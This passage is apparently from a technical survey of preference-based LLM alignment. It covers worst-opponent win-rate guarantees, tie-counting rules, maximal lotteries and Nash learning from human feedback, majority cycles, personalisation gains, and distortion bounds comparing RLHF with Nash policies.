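A guarantee for each user would have to hold against every opponent, including the one that is hardest for that user. That opponent always gives the user's favourite response, so the policy can at best tie, by giving the same response. If a population has ten different favourites, any policy must give at least one of them a probability of 10% or less. With one response per prompt, a strong guarantee for every user is therefore impossible unless most users share a favourite.

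Cai and Zheng point out that the weaker guarantee still has one consequence for groups: a policy with a win rate of at least $c$ against every opponent must sometimes produce any response that is the favourite of more than a share $1-c$ of users. If it never did, an opponent that always gave that response would win more than $1-c$ of the time. With $c$ at 50%, a policy for the example population must sometimes produce A, the favourite of 55%, but it doesn't have to produce B.

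Cai and Zheng require the bound to hold for each prompt separately. This is stronger than a bound on the average over prompts, since a policy could average 55% by winning 100% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% on the rest. Even under the stronger bound, the same person could be in the losing minority on every prompt.

### Ties

For a population of users with different rankings, Cai and Zheng count it as a win for the policy when the opponent gives the same response. The two win rates then add up to 100% only if the opponent's rate counts strict wins alone. Against a copy of itself, the coin-toss policy has a win rate of 75% under this rule, 50% if ties count as half a win, and 25% if only strict wins count. For "always A" against itself, the win rates are 100%, 50% and 0%.

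A win-rate guarantee therefore needs a stated rule for ties. If ties count as half, no policy can guarantee more than 50% against every opponent, because its win rate against a copy of itself is exactly 50%. If ties count as wins, this limit doesn't apply, and "always A" has a win rate of at least 55% against every opponent in the example. The two rules give the same win rate when the two policies never produce the same response.

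In practice, two language models rarely write identical answers, and most ties come from annotators who cannot or will not choose. A common solution is to count each of these ties as half a win. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, uses the formula

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{ties}+\text{losses}}.$$

Frequent ties pull this win rate towards 50%. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked people to compare two chatbots overall and on several specific qualities. About 10% of the overall judgements were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. With that many ties, a model that won every remaining comparison would have a win rate of only 67.5%. Tie rates also differed between groups, from 9.7% of overall judgements among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5%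 among those aged 55 and over. Part of a difference between two age groups' win rates may therefore come from how readily each group picks a winner.

Counting a tie as half a win can also hide disagreement between annotators. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of language models that simulate judges' questions in court hearings, gave some comparisons to more than one annotator. If the annotators chose opposite models, it labeled the comparison "disagree" and then counted it as a tie. Two annotators with opposite preferences (per-user win rates of 100% and 0%) therefore contribute the same to the published average as two who each see no difference (50% and 50%).

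### Comparing sets of responses

A policy may also produce several responses and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng extend the definition to this case by comparing each user's favourite from the policy's set with their favourite from the opponent's. In the example, {A, B} contains every user's first choice, so no opponent can strictly beat it for any user. Against "always B", users who like detail prefer A, and for the other users the two policies tie. The population win rate of {A, B} is therefore 100% if ties count as wins and 77.5% if they count as half.

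Sets can contain the same response twice, which makes it necessary to decide whether a second copy helps. Suppose a user's utilities for A and B are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Compared one to one, each response wins half the time. Cai and Zheng show that there are then two reasonable answers for {A, A} against {B}:

- If each copy of A gets a new draw, there are three draws, each equally likely to be the highest. Two belong to A, so {A, A} wins with probability 2/3.
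- If both copies of A share one draw, the second copy changes nothing, and {A, A} wins with probability 1/2.

The Plackett–Luce model uses new draws for each comparison, while a population of rankings uses the same draws across comparisons. Both versions predict an even split between A and B, so data on single pairs cannot show which is right.

For identical text, sharing seems more realistic, because reading the same answer twice gives the user nothing new. New draws make more sense if the "copies" are differently worded answers with the same content, since the user may happen to prefer one wording. The choice has a large effect for bigger sets. With new draws, nine copies of A beat an equally good B 90% of the time, so a set can have a high win rate without offering any variety.

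Ties between sets need a rule too. Cai and Zheng also consider picking one of the tied copies at random and giving the win to its side. If users have rankings, {A, A} then beats {A} with probability 2/3, compared with probability 1 when ties count as wins.

### What published win rates measure

Many published win rates come from a single language-model judge. *MixDPO* (2026) presents a training method meant to accommodate differing preferences, but it measures success with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4-Turbo picks the better of two responses. The trained model's opponent is the same model before preference training, and the test uses 425 examples from each dataset. If GPT-4-Turbo is counted as a user, the result is one user's win rate, averaged over prompts.

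The paper cites earlier evidence that AlpacaEval's win rates correlate strongly with human judgements. This is a reason to trust the judge on average preferences, but a weaker reason to trust it where people differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings per example and compared them with ratings from language models, reward models and dedicated judge models. The correlations were substantially lower on examples where annotators disagreed strongly, and per-user win rates vary most on those examples.

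Using several judge models does not necessarily help. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a model's preferences as a mixture of several orderings. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings even though some of their underlying orderings disagreed. Some of the underlying orderings of DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B agreed, but their overall rankings differed. Similar overall rankings are therefore poor evidence that judges have the same preferences.

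Human evaluations usually pool ratings from many annotators. For *Command A*, an average of 65 annotators contributed to each evaluation of 800 samples, or about 12 samples per person. The resulting win rate estimates how the model performs against one fixed competitor across the population of annotators. It does not show whether the losses were spread evenly or came from the same few people.

The range of opponents is narrow too. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses selected to reflect different values. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the values in the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model generated four responses to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional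 values. Comparing such models only with each other leaves out an opponent that many people would choose, so it is a poor measure of the worst-opponent win rate.

### Results by group and by person

Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, provide one of the largest breakdowns by group. They used the company's platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose a winner or a tie. The researchers estimated how many points each of 28 models would earn against the other 27, with half a point for a tie. Dividing that total by 27 gives the model's average win rate, which is its Borda score when all the other models count equally.

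Rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it dropped from second to tenth. However, ranks exaggerate small differences when models are close, and Petrova and colleagues found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable.

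Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, looked for pairs of models where the majority preference reverses between groups. They used 37,109 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous models on their own prompts, and grouped the votes by prompt language. For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that two randomly chosen groups had opposite majorities, with larger groups more likely to be chosen. This probability was between 42% and 47% for the five most disputed pairs.

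This result looks large, given that the reported counts imply a maximum of 50%, but the measure treats a majority of 51% like a unanimous one. The data are also thin. The most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. With 253 pairs to choose from, chance alone would produce some apparent reversals. The result suggests that users of different languages may disagree about particular models, but it does not establish how strongly.

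Per-user win rates require many judgements from the same person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to collecting enough of them than most studies. It invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated responses for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person compared the same four models, without knowing which was which, in conversations on four themes. One model had learned from that person's earlier ratings, one had learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and one received a description of the person in its prompt. The fourth was the unmodified base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

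| Model | Share of first choices | Implied win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | 59% |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 57% |
| Base model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | 44% |

The last column converts the odds ratios that Kirk and colleagues report into win rates, assuming that the odds between two models do not depend on the other two. Under the same assumption, the individually tuned model would beat the pooled one 53% of the time. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. Most of the improvement came from learning what this diverse group liked in general, and adapting to the individual added little. Some of the improvement came from length, since both tuned models wrote longer responses and people tended to choose longer ones.

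These are still averages over people. Four comparisons per person are too few to estimate individual win rates. If a model's true win rate against some opponent were 50% for each of the 530 participants, it would still lose all four comparisons for about 33 of them by chance, and the minimum over users would appear to be 0%. Even with 25 comparisons per person, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points. The results also depend on how people are asked for their preferences. In the same conversations, people's ratings and the prices they said they would pay for each model gave the same best model only 72% of the time.

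Simulated users would be a cheap way to collect more judgements. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, based on their demographic details and their own account of their values and preferences. The simulation recovered the overall order of the four models, but its accuracy on individual judgements was far below the limit set by how consistently people judge. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) instead gave language models examples of each evaluator's past judgements, but their predictions were not significantly more accurate than always guessing that person's most common label. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for estimating some population win rates, but the evidence does not support using them to estimate win rates for individual users.

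Suitable real-world data are becoming available. Zhang and colleagues have released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged the same responses for more than 2,500 of its prompts, so researchers can see disagreement on a single prompt. Many annotators also contributed multiple conversations, which lets researchers check whether the same people's preferences keep losing.

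## What is the best guarantee a single response can give?

For any population, some policy has a population win rate of at least 50% against every opponent. As the previous section showed, no policy can guarantee more if ties count as half a win. The proof that such a policy exists treats choosing a policy as a move in a game.

### A game between two policies

Two players each choose a policy for the same prompt. The first player's payoff is the population win rate $W_D(\pi,\pi')$, and the second player's payoff is the remainder. Both may choose policies that randomise. The second player knows the first policy's probabilities but not which response it will draw. The first player therefore looks for the policy with the highest worst-opponent win rate:

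$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;W_D(\pi,\pi').$$

When ties count as half, the game is symmetric, because the win rates of two policies against each other add up to 1.

Choosing second looks like a large advantage. In the population with circular preferences, a policy that always gives the formal response wins only a third of the time against one that always gives the funny response, and every other fixed response has a rival that beats it equally badly. Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) shows that this advantage disappears when both sides can randomise:

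$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}W_D(\pi,\pi')=\min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi}W_D(\pi,\pi').$$

The theorem applies because the number of possible responses is finite (language models have a maximum output length) and the payoff is linear in each side's probabilities.

On the right-hand side, the policy $\pi$ is chosen after the opponent, so it can copy the opponent and get a win rate of ½. The right-hand side is therefore at least ½. On the left-hand side, the opponent can copy the policy, so the left-hand side is at most ½. Since the two sides are equal, both are ½.

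A policy that reaches this value is a *Nash policy*. If both players use it, neither can do better by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The proof needs only that the two shares for each pair add up to 100%, so it holds however much the users disagree.

If ties count as wins, the upper limit doesn't apply, and an equal mix of the three circular responses guarantees 67%. But Cai and Zheng show that the benefit can shrink as the number of responses, $m$, grows, because for some populations no policy can guarantee more than about $\tfrac12(1+1/m)$. With 1,000 responses, that is about 50.05%. The calculations below count ties as half a win.

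### From maximal lotteries to Nash learning

Voting theorists call this policy a *maximal lottery*. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, credit the idea to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). For each pair of options, let $M(y,y')$ be the number of voters who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the number who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $\pi$ over the options such that, for every other distribution $\pi'$,

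$$\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,M(y,y')\,\pi'(y')\;\ge\;0.$$

Dividing by the number of voters turns the left-hand side into $2W_D(\pi,\pi')-1$, so the condition is the same as a win rate of at least 50% against every opponent.

Machine learning researchers reached the same solution while studying how to learn from comparisons. Swamy and colleagues call it the Minimax Winner in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), where they test their approach on simulated control tasks. They note that Dudík and others had studied it in 2015 as the "von Neumann winner". Munos, Valko and colleagues developed the version for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and others with considering this kind of objective first.

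Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The developer then trains a policy towards the Nash policy of the game that these predictions define. In practice, the objective also includes a KL penalty, as in RLHF.

Real annotators are sometimes indifferent between two responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the result is still a maximal lottery if indifference counts as half a preference for each response. Developers get this weighting if indifferent annotators choose at random. But indifferent annotators may instead favour the response they see first, so developers should randomise the order.

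### What a reward maximiser promises

As the Borda result showed, a policy that maximises a fitted reward gives the response with the highest average win rate against the pool of responses that annotators compared. The Nash policy instead maximises its lowest win rate against any opponent. In the example population, the two goals lead to different responses. The average in the table weights the three opponents equally.

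| Policy | Against always A | Against always B | Against always C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 55% | 55% | 53.3% | 50% |
| Always B | 45% | 50% | 100% | 65% | 45% |
| A or B by coin toss | 47.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 59.2% | 47.5% |

Always giving B lowers the guarantee by only five points here, but the loss can be much larger when the pool has more responses. Suppose there are 20 responses, and 94% of users rank A first and B second. The other 6% rank B first and A last. B has the highest Borda score, because it gains 19 places over A with the small group and loses only one place with the large group. A reward maximiser would therefore give B, which beats A only 6% of the time.

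If the population follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this conflict disappears. The response with the highest reward then wins a majority against every other, so an unrestricted reward maximiser and the Nash policy both choose it. The conflict can return when the developer restricts the policy, for example by keeping it close to the reference model. Suppose the opponent always gives a response with a reward of 0, and the developer's policy gives a response with a reward of 10 in 30% of cases and −1 in the other 70%. The policy's average reward is higher, at 2.3, but it wins only 48.8% of the time, because a very large reward adds little to the win rate once a response is almost certain to win.

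Munos and colleagues see another advantage in the preference model. Unlike a fitted reward, it learns each pair separately, so with enough data its predictions do not depend on how often annotators compared each pair. But with limited data, it still has to extrapolate to pairs they rarely compared.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this difference on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated users. As in the example population, 60% of users ranked blue (A) over red (B) over green (C), and 40% ranked red over green over blue. The policy trained on a reward model almost always answered red, while the one trained towards a maximal lottery almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, both policies answered blue.

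These experiments confirm that when there are three one-word answers, the algorithms can find the solutions the theory predicts. They do not show that users of a real chatbot would prefer the result.

### The case for maximal lotteries

The colour experiment illustrates the main argument for maximal lotteries. When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always chooses it. Adding a response that loses to this winner therefore doesn't change the result.

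Unlike the standard reward fit, maximal lotteries also handle clones well. If the pool for the circular population contains two near-identical formal responses, they share the one-third probability that a single formal response would get.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also appeal to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They cite a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies a version of these conditions for random choices.

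Majority margins satisfy Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the Nash policy's output can still depend on which responses are available. The margin between the formal and the friendly response is the same whether or not a funny response exists. With only the first two available, the policy always gives the formal one. When the funny response is added, the policy gives each response a third of the time.

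The argument also depends on taking the comparisons at face value. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what it means for someone to prefer one text to another, and that a response suited to a comedy show may not suit a workplace. They also note that preferences change over time and that the annotators need to be representative.

### When the policy mixes and when it does not

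In the circular population, the Nash policy chooses each of the three responses with equal probability. As calculated earlier, it has a win rate of 50% against each of them.

The policy for the example population has no such variety. A wins a majority against both B and C, so any policy that sometimes gives B or C wins less than half the time against "always A". The only Nash policy therefore always gives A, which 45% of users rank last. Tossing a coin between A and B would give those users their favourite half the time and lower the guarantee by just 2.5 points, to 47.5%. A developer who maximises the worst-opponent win rate has to reject the coin toss, however small A's majority is.

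Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no two responses are exactly tied, the Nash policy gives a single response when there is a Condorcet winner and mixes responses when there is none. A mix must include at least three responses. If it had only two, one would beat the other, and an opponent who always gave the stronger one would win more than half the time.

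A majority cycle is not enough to make the Nash policy mix responses. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth. In another, all four responses form a cycle, but the Nash policy gives only three of them.

Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, and Munos and colleagues argue that it fits diverse preferences better than a single response does. But the probabilities don't generally match the sizes of the groups, although equal thirds look fair in the symmetric case. With three responses in a cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the *other two*. The following population is an example.

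| Ranking | Share of users | Probability of their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, friendly, funny | 40% | 20% |
| Friendly, funny, formal | 20% | 20% |
| Funny, formal, friendly | 40% | 60% |

The formal response beats the friendly one 80 to 20, while the other two majorities are 60 to 40. The policy gives the funny response most often because it beats the formal one. Two groups of the same size therefore get their favourite at very different rates. The mix protects the policy from losing to an opponent, and any representation of minorities is a side effect.

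Munos and colleagues also argue that a Nash policy responds more smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, three types of user each have a firm opinion about one pair of responses, and the combined preferences form a cycle. When one type's share of the population rises from slightly below a third to slightly above it, a reward maximiser switches abruptly from one response to another, while the probabilities in the Nash policy barely change.

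This advantage depends on the population. In the main example, if the share of users who like detail falls from 51% to 49%, the Nash policy switches from always giving A to always giving B. A reward maximiser trained on data in which each pair appears equally often would give B in both cases.

### How common are majority cycles?

How often the Nash policy mixes depends on how often majorities fail to produce a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues first show that, if there are no exact ties, a reward can rank every pair in the same order as the majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. Any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to look for cycles of three.

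Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues sampled the shares of users who hold each ranking, treating all combinations of shares as equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. The other 94% have a Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy gives a single response. Real populations need not resemble random combinations, but this result suggests mixing would be unusual with only three responses.

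Their main theorems concern large numbers of responses and assume that a fixed number of labelers, at least three, each draw a ranking independently. In the simplest case, all rankings are equally likely. More generally, they follow the Plackett–Luce formula, with a positive weight for each response in place of $e^r$. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses, $n$, grows.

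Under these assumptions, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $m$ is now the number of labelers and $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half of it, rounded up. With three labelers this is $1/\sqrt n$, so having four times as many responses roughly halves the chance of a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences and that Nash policies will almost certainly mix.

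That conclusion is too strong, because the theorems describe majorities within a small panel of labelers. Under the weighted model, the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another is a Bradley–Terry probability. If the weights all differ, the population has no majority cycles, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner.

For example, suppose one response has a weight of 10 and 100 others each have a weight of 1. Each labeler prefers the first response to any given rival with probability 10/11, or 91%. In a panel of three, the chance that at least two labelers prefer the rival is 2.3%, so on average about two of the 100 rivals will beat the first response. With 101 labelers, it is practically impossible for a majority to prefer a rival.

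The theorems are therefore a good reason not to trust majorities based on a few labels per pair. They provide little evidence about how often large populations have cycles, because that depends on whether groups of users have stable preferences that conflict in a circular way, a possibility the weighted model rules out. Liu and colleagues cite Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) for cycles in real data, but they cite no estimate of how common cycles are among responses to a prompt.

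### Would a different payoff help?

The game's payoff can be a function of the win rate instead of the win rate itself. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace each pairwise share $t$ with a payoff $\Psi(t)$ and ask which choices of $\Psi$ preserve properties that voting theorists value. One of these properties involves the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response.

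| Property of the resulting policy | Condition on the payoff |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner, if there is one | $\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t>\tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t<\tfrac12$ |
| Also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | $\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)\ge2\Psi(\tfrac12)$, and $\Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t<\tfrac12$ |
| Never gives a response outside the Smith set | $\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)$, and $\Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t<\tfrac12$ |

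The last two rows assume that $\Psi$ has no jump at ½. The win rate, $\Psi(t)=t$, and the log-odds, $\Psi(t)=\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, both meet all three conditions.

Shi and colleagues interpret the first condition as a sign of robustness. A preference model's errors act like a change of payoff, so the policy still finds the Condorcet winner if the model gets the direction of every majority right. This helps when majorities are large, but when 51% of users prefer one response, a small error can make the model predict the wrong majority.

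The third condition is that the model's predicted probability that response A is preferred to B and its predicted probability that B is preferred to A add up to 100%. Several preference models in use do not ensure this, so the resulting policy may give responses outside the Smith set.

These conditions preserve the voting properties but not the 50% guarantee. In the 40–20–40 population above, using log-odds as the game's payoff would raise the probability of the funny response from 60% to 63%. The policy would then win only 49.2% of the time against "always friendly".

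If 51% of users prefer one of two responses, a developer may want the policy to give that response 51% of the time rather than always. Xiao and others call this *preference matching*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means giving each response a probability proportional to $e^r$. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff that depends only on the pairwise shares can make the preference-matching policy the unique Nash policy in every case.

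Payoffs that satisfy the first condition in the table can't produce matching, because a Bradley–Terry population without ties always has a Condorcet winner and the policy always gives that response. The theorem extends this result to other smooth payoffs. Matching becomes possible if the payoff can also depend on the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. According to Shi and colleagues, a modified form of RLHF can also produce matching, so the obstacle is this type of game.

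### A policy that knows the user

All these policies treat every user the same. A policy that knows who is asking can do better, and the possible gain is easy to calculate for two responses. Let $z$ be a particular user's chance of preferring the first response to the second. If the policy knows $z$, it can give the response that this user is more likely to prefer, and succeed with probability $\max(z,1-z)$. A policy that doesn't know the user has to make the same choice for everyone, so its best average is $\max(\mathbb E[z],1-\mathbb E[z])$. The first policy does at least as well on average:

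$$\mathbb E\big[\max(z,1-z)\big]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb E[z],\,1-\mathbb E[z]\big).$$

This holds because each user's maximum is at least $z$ and at least $1-z$, so its average is at least the average of either one. Since $\max(z,1-z)=\tfrac12+|z-\tfrac12|$, the gain from knowing the user is

$$\mathbb E\,\big|z-\tfrac12\big|-\big|\mathbb E[z]-\tfrac12\big|.$$

The gain from personalisation is zero when all users lean the same way, even if some have much stronger preferences than others. For A against B in the example, $z$ is 1 for 55% of users and 0 for the rest. A policy that conditions on the user gives the preferred response every time, compared with 55% of the time for one that does not. If all users were instead identical and preferred A with a probability of 55%, conditioning on the user would add nothing. Both populations have the same pairwise share, so the gain from personalisation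 cannot be calculated from the matrix.

Tailoring the response to each user also raises the worst-opponent win rate above 50%, as long as the opponent can't do the same. A policy that gives A to users who like detail and B to the others ties with "always A" for 55% of users and wins for the other 45%, so its win rate is 72.5%. It does even better against "always B" and "always C". An opponent that can also tailor its responses can copy the policy and bring the worst-opponent win rate back to 50%.

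These figures apply to a policy that always knows the user's group. If the policy instead identifies each user's group correctly with probability $q$, it gives the user their preferred one of A and B with probability $q$, so it does better than giving everyone A only if $q > 0.55$.

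## Does winning comparisons mean that users are satisfied on average?

A Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every opponent. But a response can lose most comparisons with another response and still give users more utility on average, because comparisons don't measure how much the choice matters to each user.

### How comparisons hide strength of preference

Suppose 30% of users gain 4 units of utility if they get response $y$ instead of $y'$, and the other 70% lose 1 unit. The average gain from $y$ is $0.3\times4-0.7\times1=0.5$. If each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model, the share of comparisons that $y$ wins is

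$$0.3\,\sigma(4)+0.7\,\sigma(-1)=0.295+0.188=0.483.$$

So $y$ loses 48.3 to 51.7. If these are the only two responses, a fitted reward and a Nash policy both favour $y'$, even with unlimited labels.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A utility gap of 4 moves a user's choice probability 48 percentage points from 50%, only about twice as far as a gap of 1 does (23 points). That is too little to make up for the group's smaller size.

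The randomness in people's choices reveals some of the intensity of their preferences. If users always chose the response they preferred, $y$ would win only 30% of comparisons. If their choices were more random, $y$ could win a majority. For example, halving both gaps raises its share to 52.9%, because the curve is almost straight near zero, so small gaps affect the vote roughly in proportion to their size.

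The firm rankings in the example population don't show how strongly users prefer one response to the other. "Always A" has a higher average utility than "always B" unless the 45% of users who prefer B care, on average, at least 55/45 (about 1.22) times as much about the difference as the 55% who prefer A.

### Measuring the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. They give each user $i$ a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response. The average utility of a policy is

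$$U_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u_i(y)\big],$$

where $D$ is now a distribution over users' utilities instead of their rankings. User $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))\big)$. In this section, $\beta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Gölz and colleagues call it a temperature, although a higher value means less randomness. At $\beta=5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

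The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio

$$\sup_{D}\;\frac{\max_{\pi^*}U_D(\pi^*)}{U_D(\pi_D)},$$

where $\pi_D$ is the policy that the method produces from unlimited comparisons by the population $D$. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility, and that no higher fraction holds for every population. If the policy has to stay within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, it competes only with other policies inside that limit.

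To put the opening example on this scale, we divide the gaps by 4 and set $\beta$ to 4. The 30% then value $y$ at 1 and $y'$ at 0, and the other 70% value $y$ at 0 and $y'$ at 0.25. The average value is 0.3 for $y$ and 0.175 for $y'$, so a method that chooses $y'$ gets an average 1.71 times smaller than it would with $y$.

That factor depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If the 70% instead value the two responses at 0.75 and 1, they make the same choices, and $y$'s average utility is still 0.125 higher. But the averages are now 0.825 and 0.7, so the factor is only 1.18. Comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, because choices depend only on differences in utility.

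### From win rates to average utility

If the chance of winning were a linear function of utility, a developer could average the votes and read off the average utilities. The logistic curve isn't linear, but Gölz and colleagues bound it with straight lines. For a utility gap $d$ between 0 and 1,

$$\beta\ell d\;\le\;\sigma(\beta d)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta Ld,\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

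The upper line is the tangent at zero, where the curve is steepest. The lower line joins the points on the curve at gaps of 0 and 1. For any two utilities $u$ and $v$, it follows that

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta(Lu-\ell v).$$

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a short proof in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If $u$ is at least $v$, the tangent gives an upper bound of $\beta L(u-v)$, and replacing $L$ with the smaller $\ell$ in front of $v$ cannot lower it. If $u$ is below $v$, the lower line gives an upper bound of $\beta\ell(u-v)$ because the signs reverse, and replacing $\ell$ with $L$ in front of $u$ cannot lower it.

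The right-hand side is linear, so it survives averaging over users and responses:

$$W_D(\pi,\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big(L\,U_D(\pi)-\ell\,U_D(\pi')\big).$$

Now let $\pi$ be the Nash policy and $\pi'$ the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, including this one, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging gives

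$$\frac{U_D(\pi^*)}{U_D(\pi)}\;\le\;\frac{L}{\ell}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=5$ the bound is 2.53, so the Nash policy achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility. For large $\beta$ the bound is close to $\beta/2$. Gölz and colleagues write it as $(\tfrac12+o(1))\beta$, where $o(1)$ vanishes as $\beta$ grows. They suggest that users might choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. That rate corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

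The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses. But when voters have firm rankings, the distortion of even the best randomised voting rule grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options. Some inconsistency in people's answers is therefore useful, because it reveals something about how much they care.

A KL limit doesn't weaken the guarantee. Developers usually use a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, but Gölz and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the Nash policy is compared with every policy no further from the reference model than itself. This comparison can be undemanding, because if the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy identical to the reference model, there is no other policy to compare it with.

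The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. With one comparison per user, the main error term is roughly proportional to $1/(\mu_{\min}\sqrt n)$, where $n$ is the number of users and $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest response in the comparison data. If the rarest response becomes ten times rarer, the developer needs about a hundred times as many users for the same bound. This is a serious limitation for language models, which can produce an enormous number of responses.

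### Why no method can guarantee more

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method has a lower distortion than the Nash policy. In their example, a minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and gives all the others the same small utility. The two groups are sized so that comparisons between any two responses split evenly.

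At $\beta=5$, if the majority's small utility is 0.1, the minority has to be 19.9% of users. The special response then has an average utility of 0.199, compared with 0.080 for each of the others. This is a ratio of 2.48, and it approaches 2.53 as the majority's small utility approaches zero. But each response wins every comparison with probability 1/2, whichever response is the special one. The comparisons therefore give a method no information about which response is special, and with many responses it will usually pick the wrong one.

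If each user makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns within each user's answers. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* shows that, with enough comparisons per user, a method can rank options by average utility. Standard RLHF and Nash policies don't use these patterns and are still subject to the lower bound.

### How much RLHF can lose

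Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most $(L/\ell)^2$. This is the square of the bound for the Nash policy because the proof uses the straight-line inequality twice, once to compare the Borda winner with the average response in the data and once to compare that average with the best response.

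| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the Nash policy | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

They also prove that RLHF's distortion is at least $(1-o(1))\beta$, about twice that of the Nash policy when $\beta$ is large. The exact value is unknown, but for large $\beta$ it lies between $\beta$ and roughly $\beta^2/4$.

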